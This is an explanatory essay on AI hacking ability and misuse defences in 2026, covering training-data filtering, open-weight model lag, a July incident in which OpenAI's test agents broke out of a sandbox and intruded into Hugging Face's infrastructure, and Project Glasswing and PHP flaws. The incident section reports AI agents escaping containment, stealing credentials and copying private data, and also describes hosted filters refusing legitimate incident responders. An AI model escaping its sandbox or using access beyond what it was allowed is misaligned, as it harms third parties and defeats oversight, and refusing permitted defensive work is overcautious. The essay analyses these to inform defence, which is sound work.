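The provisional mapping of refusal training to armour fails badly for open-weight models. An enemy has to get through a ship's armour as the builders left it, but the user of an open-weight model can remove the refusals before misusing it. Before release, the developer can still try to train a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

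### The hacking lessons left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, tried this in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes in full what Moonshot did about the model's hacking ability. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody was trying to teach it that. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left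 in.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run the attacker's code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

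The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the danger remained. The score had risen 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to the uncut version, and the cuts reversed about a sixth of that rise. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker could make up the difference with one or two extra attempts per task. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some may stay out of reach.

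Unless Moonshot's search missed a lot of security material, most of the rise must have come from elsewhere. General programming skill is the most likely source, because someone who can read unfamiliar code and work out why it fails can already do much of what is needed to exploit it. Moonshot could not remove that skill without spoiling the model for the programmers it was built for. It also left the original training text unchanged, and the test itself supplied much of the information the model needed.

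According to Maier, Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, an open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7% on the same test, so keeping K3.1 Pro private would have denied attackers little. But a rule based on comparison with closed models sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be, because it allows an open equivalent of the best closed models a few months after their release, without their filters and account monitoring.

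### Removing biology from the training text

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with biology, partly because they started earlier. They trained small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents passed. The strict version discarded the rest. In a milder version, used for the last part of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

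The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did badly on these questions but no worse than the other models on unrelated subjects. Next, they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

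However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the prompt or let them look up. The researchers added a second defence that helped with this problem, called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The full training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attempt to reverse the filtering, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a serious attacker from restoring the knowledge. The greater obstacle is probably finding and recognising enough of the right text, which would be easier for a trained biologist than for a novice. The models were also small, and a much larger one might be able to infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained after filtering.

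The biological result looks much better than Moonshot's, but it came from multiple-choice questions, which test what a model knows, while Moonshot's test required the model to carry out the task. Filtering still seems likely to suit biology better, because some dangerous biology consists of specialised facts that most users never need, whereas hacking draws on skills that programmers want. An open-weight developer with money for one more safeguard should probably spend it on filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. Most of the protection against hacking will have to come from the defences of the systems being attacked.

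### How far behind the open models are

Filters on the best hosted models do most good while no open-weight model can match them, and that period seems to be short. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured it with an index that puts the results of many tests on one scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it:

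lag today = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model, which reduces it. None had come out by 3 December, so the lag had reached 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

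The research organisation Epoch AI used the same idea for cybersecurity alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the leading open model in mid-October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

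AISI used release dates to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from February, and about as well on long simulated attacks as a closed model from the previous November. Epoch AI estimated that the average lag in general ability since January 2026 was four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag by comparing the length of tasks the models could handle.

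| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates of three months and of six or seven probably differ largely because they measure different abilities, since Epoch AI's own figure for general ability was also lower. Closed models improved sharply at hacking in April, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps since it began testing, and in October GLM-5.3 was still just short of those models. The dates also matter, because Epoch AI made its cybersecurity estimate before the weights of K3.1 Pro were public, and the lag in hacking may have shrunk since then. It had already been shrinking from the 6 to 10 months that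 AISI measured in 2025.

All of these figures depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. For instance, a test that has become easy for all models makes the gap look smaller than it is. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a hospital can't count on the gap being longer than measured, and would be wise to plan for three months.

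### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that a strategy against misuse should centre on this lag. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* was her response to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and requiring safeguards.

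Toner distinguishes between knowing who is building the most advanced model and stopping a novice from hacking the power grid. A government can do the first by watching the few organisations with enough computing power, and the cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising. The second requires controlling a fixed level of ability, which quickly becomes cheaper to reach once someone has reached it. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

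Real nuclear controls have not had this problem. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they were enforceable, to a degree, because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. They still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can teach the operators of power and water systems what to expect, build the newest models into defensive software and plan how to recover from a large attack. These measures are all adaptation as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the term. In her view, delaying the spread of the ability or forecasting it sooner can lengthen the buffer.

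The weak point, as Toner acknowledges, is the length of the buffer. She wrote of a lag of months or years, and estimates for 2026 range from three to seven months. An organisation can install many patches in that time, but it can rarely replace old equipment or retrain its whole staff. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her case against permanent control is convincing, but it does not show that defenders will be ready.

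### What delay and hardware still prevent

People who favour restrictions can reply that a temporary barrier is enough, because an attack delayed by six months may meet a patched system, and some attackers will have given up or been arrested. Developers of open models do sometimes delay releases. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work. Toner supports limited delays of this sort, so the dispute is mostly about how long they should last and how much freedom to give up for them.

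Hardware is also an obstacle. The weights of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a teenager with a gaming computer can't run the model at a useful speed. Buying access is far cheaper. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for roughly comparable closed models. But those are the developers' advertised prices for using the models on their own servers, where they can monitor and ban users like any other provider. An attacker who wants to avoid that monitoring has to buy or rent the machines.

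This should keep out many people acting alone, but it is less likely to stop an organised criminal group, which could spread the cost over many attacks or sell access to others. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years, so the obstacle is temporary for any given level of ability.

### What a cheap capability leaves to pay for

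Mozilla publishes some security fixes for Firefox before the corrected browser reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Running the model cost roughly $1,000 for each, though the full cost of an attack could be higher.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and has long supported open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that finding an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. For example, an attacker with a browser exploit would still need to set up a web page and get people to visit it before their browsers updated.

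Tests of whole attacks leave out some steps. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 stages, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed all of them once in ten attempts. According to NIST, it reached stage 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. If a run cost $100, one complete success would cost about $1,000, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But the testers had given the model its initial access to the network, and nobody was defending the network. On a real network, the nine failures might have alerted someone before the success.

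Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack on a hospital takes $20,000 of expert work, plus $10,000 to get a working password and collect the ransom without being caught. A model that does the expert work for $1,000 cuts the total from $30,000 to $11,000, but even a free model could not bring it below $10,000. If the hospital then doubles the other costs by making passwords harder to use and ransoms harder to collect, the total rises to $21,000. Once the model is cheap, the defender can add more to the attacker's total by raising those other costs than by making the model slightly more expensive. The other costs are likely to be a larger share of the total for an attack that needs special materials or practice in a laboratory.

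Lambert offers some early evidence on how much harm to expect. In early autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. He added that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. By 30 October, after a run of serious software flaws had become public, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. His comparison may have been premature, since Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. A month without apparent harm is also weak evidence when nobody can monitor how people use the model, because the first report of an attack has to come from a victim who notices it.

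## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, noticed an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents, models that carry out long series of computer commands by themselves, had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. The company did not know whose agents they were, but four days later OpenAI worked out that they were its own.

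### An accident during a test

OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. According to its August technical report, it ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. It switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. The agents kept trying, got out of the sandbox through a flaw in a supporting service, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

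The intrusion was an accident rather than deliberate misuse, since nobody meant to attack the company. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the responders had to do much the same work as in a deliberate attack. They had to find the intruder without knowing who it was, shut it out and replace what it had stolen. The incident is therefore fairly good evidence about detection and recovery.

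The intrusion is poor evidence about refusals and filters, because the agents ran with the filters off. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. That is plausible, since the test consists of writing exploits, but the company has an interest in making the claim. Without the filters, the agents were closer to an open-weight model whose user has removed the refusals.

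### Two days before anyone put the signals together

The times below come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's technical timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
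| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first get secrets out of Hugging Face's live systems |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face has cut the agents off, and their last recorded action takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own test |

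Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and pick out the few that matter. The company credits this system with exposing the intrusion by linking several signals. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the company later admitted its tools had produced warnings during the attack and nobody had given them enough priority. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That probably means Monday, about two days after the agents first got in. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

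OpenAI was slower still, although its warnings came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before the alert of 27 June. Work continued despite these warnings, as it had on USS Bonhomme Richard despite 14 failed fire drills. OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face therefore had to respond without a warning from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had noticed the misuse in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 and warned the victims.

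A deliberate attacker would probably have been harder to notice. According to the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel held by the security training organisation, nobody had told the agents to be quiet, so they were loud and repetitive. Even so, each of their early probes looked too harmless for Hugging Face's staff to investigate. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an industry post-mortem of the incident, makes this point for the SANS Institute and recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Agents are bad at telling these from real ones, and nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so a single attempt is a strong warning. A fake password is useful mainly as an alarm, rather than as a diversion like a ship's chaff.

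### Rebuilding what might be clean

Once Hugging Face's staff knew about the intrusion, they closed the route the agents had used, removed the footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, brought in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The team rebuilt far more than it could prove was damaged. By Lee's account, it restored about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left test code on the machines, and the team could not tell it apart from real malicious software. Lee thinks it is better to replace a doubtful machine than to reconstruct an attack that may not have happened there. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped write, lists three parts of the response that worked: replacing credentials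 in bulk, rebuilding from standard copies and using AI to reconstruct the timeline.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions recovered in reconstructing the intrusion. At one minute each, a single analyst would need 293 hours to read them all. Hugging Face instead ran AI agents over the log to put events in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours where the usual methods would have taken days. The SANS panel estimated about one day instead of three or four. By either estimate the work went several times faster, though neither comes from a controlled comparison.

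The speed mattered because the log was also needed to identify which credentials to replace. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and according to noze a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. A team that stopped there could have left the rest working. Replacing every credential, stolen or not, reduces this danger, but it takes longer and can interrupt services that rely on the old credentials.

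The responders also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. A careful human attacker might have deleted the logs.

### The filters that stopped the responders

To analyse the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

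Analysing the text better might not solve this. A responder and an attacker who want to know what a piece of code does may send the same words and need the same answer. Even an exchange classifier would find attack code in both the request and the answer in either case. The two people differ in who they are and what they will do next, which may not appear in the conversation.

In the investigation described in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. Running the model locally also meant that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. The model was useful to the defenders because no provider was involved, which is also what makes open-weight models hard to defend against.

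Output hardening therefore slowed damage control, though probably not by much in this case. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost, but EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places the use of GLM-5.2 after the team had contained the intrusion, so the agents were not still at large while the staff looked for another model. The delay could do much more harm to a company without the hardware or skill to make the same switch. The crew of USS Stark had a similar problem when the valves they closed cut off the magazine sprinklers.

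An average refusal rate can hide this problem. A filter that refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic across millions of conversations can still block most requests from a small group of people. Incident responders are one such group, and they need help most when an attack is under way. A fairer test of a cybersecurity filter would include a separate refusal rate for defenders.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The 2025 espionage campaign supports that view, because the attackers got Claude's help by passing off their work as legitimate security testing. If filters let through everyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would make the same claim.

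### Verified access and a model kept ready

One remedy is for providers to verify defenders' identities in advance and loosen the filters for their accounts. The filtering can then take into account who sent the text, which the text alone doesn't show. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 defenders and 100 attackers send a provider genuine attack code in a month. If the provider blocks them all, it stops 100 attackers but also locks out 900 defenders. If it has already verified 80% of the defenders, and two attackers have passed verification with stolen or false identities, 720 defenders can work and 98 attackers are still blocked.

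Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much those two attackers could do. Verified accounts are worth stealing, so the provider would need to watch them more closely than others. It could also limit what their users may do, for example by letting them analyse existing attack code but not write new exploits. That line will sometimes be hard to draw, because a defender may need a working exploit to test a repair.

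Verification also has to happen before an attack, because a company that applies on a Saturday night, with agents already in its systems, can't wait until Tuesday for approval. Lee argues that a tested model counts as a fallback, but an exception process doesn't.

His preferred remedy, and Hugging Face's, is to keep a capable open-weight model ready on machines the defender controls. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published a guide to doing this, *Be Ready Before the Attack*. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, so its advice deserves some caution, but the SANS panel reached the same conclusion. With a local model, unlike with verified access, the responder also never has to send confidential data such as stolen passwords to another company.

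A local model has drawbacks too. Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones at hacking, so an attacker with a newer model might have an advantage. A local model also needs expensive hardware and people who have practised with it. An untested model on a spare server could perform badly, as HMS Sheffield's portable pumps did. Few hospitals could maintain one, so most would probably do better to hire a security firm that keeps a model ready for many clients.

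Gadi Evron of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*, wants defenders to have access to both commercial and open-weight models. That seems sensible for anyone who can afford both, because they could switch to a local open-weight model if a commercial provider refused their requests, or to the commercial model if their own server failed.

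Hugging Face has passed its complaint on to the providers, but the main changes OpenAI has published concern the security of its own research and don't help responders whose requests a filter has blocked. OpenAI is restricting its test environments' network access, isolating risky code more strictly and extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If that monitoring raises a serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

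Anthropic decided in November to hold back new models until its misuse classifiers improve. The new classifiers would block fewer responders if they are more accurate, but more responders if they are merely stricter.

### What Hugging Face could not get back

Hugging Face had most of the advantages that had helped Stark's crew. It had skilled people, clean copies that worked when the team needed them, and enough computing power to run a large model. It also had time, since the agents were trying to get test answers and had no reason to destroy anything. A ransomware gang might have begun encrypting files on the Saturday.

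The company did worse at detecting the attack. Stark's crew felt the missile strike and could start work at once, while Hugging Face's staff probably lost two days. Its internal boundaries were also weak. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from first running their own commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. A setup mistake helped them by giving an internal account far too much power. This was an ordinary fault, like the open door that let fire through one of Stark's boundaries, and the company could have fixed it beforehand with little effort.

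Some boundaries held. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, datasets or software packages that its users download. The agents proposed a change to the company's private source code, but it never reached the live service. If it had, the damage could have spread to users.

Hugging Face could make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it could not make copied information secret again. According to Lee's early summary, the company said that the agents took no user data. The later timeline lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, apparently all connected with the test. OpenAI's report adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and put some private data in public places. Most of this probably did little harm, because the company responsible was willing to help clean up. A criminal could have sold the code or searched it for more weaknesses,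 and rebuilding would not have prevented that.

Rich Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, told the SANS panel that an adversary would next direct such a system deliberately, and that many attackers would then gain the same ability. He said neither had happened yet. The 2025 espionage campaign had already come close to the first, so defenders may have less time than his account implies. Mogull advised defenders to choose their one to three most important systems, strengthen the boundaries around those and add alarms. The battleship Nevada's all-or-nothing armour followed the same principle.

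## Project Glasswing and the PHP flaws: repairing targets before attackers arrive

Software maintainers can repair flaws before an attack, as Hugging Face could have done with its overpowered account, but only if a defender finds the flaws first and the repairs reach users in time.

### From discovery to installation

Someone who discovers a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. They check the report, write a fix and release it, and users then have to install it. Secrecy protects users until the release. After that, an attacker can compare the new code with the old, work out what changed and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A leak before the release is worse, because attackers can start before users have a fix to install.

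For any one machine:

days exposed = installation day − day an attacker first has a working exploit

A negative answer means the defender installed the fix before attackers had a working exploit. Suppose maintainers release a fix on day 70, attackers need five days to turn it into an exploit, and a hospital installs it on day 84. The hospital is exposed for nine days. Writing the fix sooner would not shorten the exposure, because the attackers would start sooner too. To shorten it, the hospital has to install the fix faster or receive it before it becomes public.

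According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the software industry usually publishes a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. That schedule is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw before then.

### A model for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and said it would not release it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before others built equally capable models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the model did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. Restricting access was a substitute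 for filters that were not yet good enough. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

The named launch partners were mostly large technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. SecurityWeek reported that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls the arrangement a "differential access program".

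None of the named partners was a hospital group or a power company. Most organisations would benefit only by installing the fixes that partners and maintainers produced. In June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, which all had to meet security requirements. It later let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. It had also begun lifting some filters on its public models for verified security professionals, though this evidently didn't help Hugging Face's staff in July.

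### Thousands found, few repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code in such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. By Anthropic's count, far fewer serious flaws had been repaired in those projects than had been found.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious open-source flaws |
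|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

Some of the 530 flaws went to maintainers who had asked for reports without a human check first, so the severity of those flaws is the model's guess. People confirmed about 91% of the flaws they checked as real, and 62% as serious.

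Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only the flaws that were patched.

By September, the 90-day window could no longer explain why so few flaws had been fixed. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted again about five months into the project and found 202 fixes. Even if all 202 came from the reports sent by May, only 13% of those reports had led to a fix that Anthropic knew of, and all of those reports were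 by then more than 90 days old. Unannounced fixes would raise that share, but they would have to be very common to raise it much. Only about a tenth of all the findings had reached a maintainer.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster, and the model mattered less than whether someone had the time and authority to change the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers, according to Anthropic.

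### What the restricted model added

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures while withholding the details.

Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports him. It puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. But the index's fifteen or so tests mostly measure how well models write exploits for known flaws.

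The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found as many flaws with the same money. The toughest test was curl, a heavily checked data-transfer library that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI's researchers think the model's advantage for defenders was probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of severity.

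If they are right, Anthropic restricted the right thing. The model was furthest ahead at writing exploits, which attackers need, and defenders without access could still search for flaws with public models. Those defenders did lose a way to confirm what they found, because a working exploit is good proof that a flaw is real. Fewer false alarms would also leave more time for repairs, since the people who check reports often write the fixes too.

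### Two years and then ten weeks

The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

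| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of the memory-limit problem |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit with AI tools |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying problem, and Calif reports that attackers could use it to run code |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October | Details leak |
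| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

The developers produced no fix for about two years, during which nobody is known to have attacked the flaw. Every option risked breaking existing software or creating a new weakness, the security team decided by consensus, and nobody had yet shown that an attack would work. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". It had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but made the memory problem its top priority only after the reports of 11 August. Developers then worked on it full time and eventually around the clock, and released the fix 71 days later.

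Those 71 days also gave the maintainers time to protect many sites before the public release. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get the fixes to the largest web hosts first, so that their customers could be safe before attackers had any new code to study.

### The leak

The PHP flaws, which allow remote code execution (RCE), or running code on someone else's machine, leaked two days before the planned release. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the forum Hacker News. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP had the fixes ready and published them about a day later.

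The foundation also accused Chainguard, which supplies software packages to other companies, of breaking the agreed secrecy (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up. Amazon's record of 17 October does suggest that at least one attacker already knew about the flaws. But a company that ships a fix early protects its own customers while letting attackers study the fix before everyone else has one.

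Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had been installed.

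### Why so few attacks succeeded

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had seen 35 attacks take control of decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. Nobody had confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim.

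Whittaker partly credits the private distribution of fixes and partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck probably mattered more in the first week, because nobody reported break-ins even on the many servers that were still unpatched. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote at the time that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. According to its chief executive, the security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers but kept it private. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

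By December the discussion had turned to whether the industry had overreacted, as Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. People would be unlikely to ask this if a wave of known break-ins had followed, but the shutdowns may still have been sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day offline costs a company $20,000 and a break-in costs $2 million. Closing the site for a day is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. On 21 October the flaws were public and most operators didn't know how hard they were to exploit, so closing was a reasonable bet. A week later it would have been a poor bet for a site that had installed the fix.

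Someone leaked a third flaw two days after the October patches, and PHP fixed it only in November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. For almost four weeks, anyone could study the flaw while users had no official fix. Sanabria had heard that it was less worrying than the first two, which may be why it caused less alarm.

### What a delay is worth

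Holding back a model or keeping a flaw secret gives defenders time, but the time does not remove any flaws by itself. A rough formula for the benefit is:

flaws repaired in time = repairs per month × months of delay

The number of repairs made before attackers arrive can't exceed the number of flaws. Nobody repaired PHP's memory-limit problem from 2024 until August 2026, so the quiet years did nothing to protect against it.

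Project Glasswing had 202 known fixes in five months, or about 40 a month. Open-weight models had nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking about six months after its announcement. At that rate, the delay allowed time for roughly 240 repairs to open-source software, out of thousands of suspected flaws, in addition to what the partners fixed in their own code. This estimate credits the restriction with some repairs that maintainers would have made anyway, but it also omits fixes that Anthropic did not know about.

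Doubling either the delay or the rate of repair would add another 240. Anthropic could not have arranged a longer delay alone, because other companies were building similar models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already public, was two to three months ahead of the same trend. Faster repair requires more people who can check reports and change the code, and money can buy that more directly than it can buy delay. The next million dollars would probably do more good paying for those people than for another scan.

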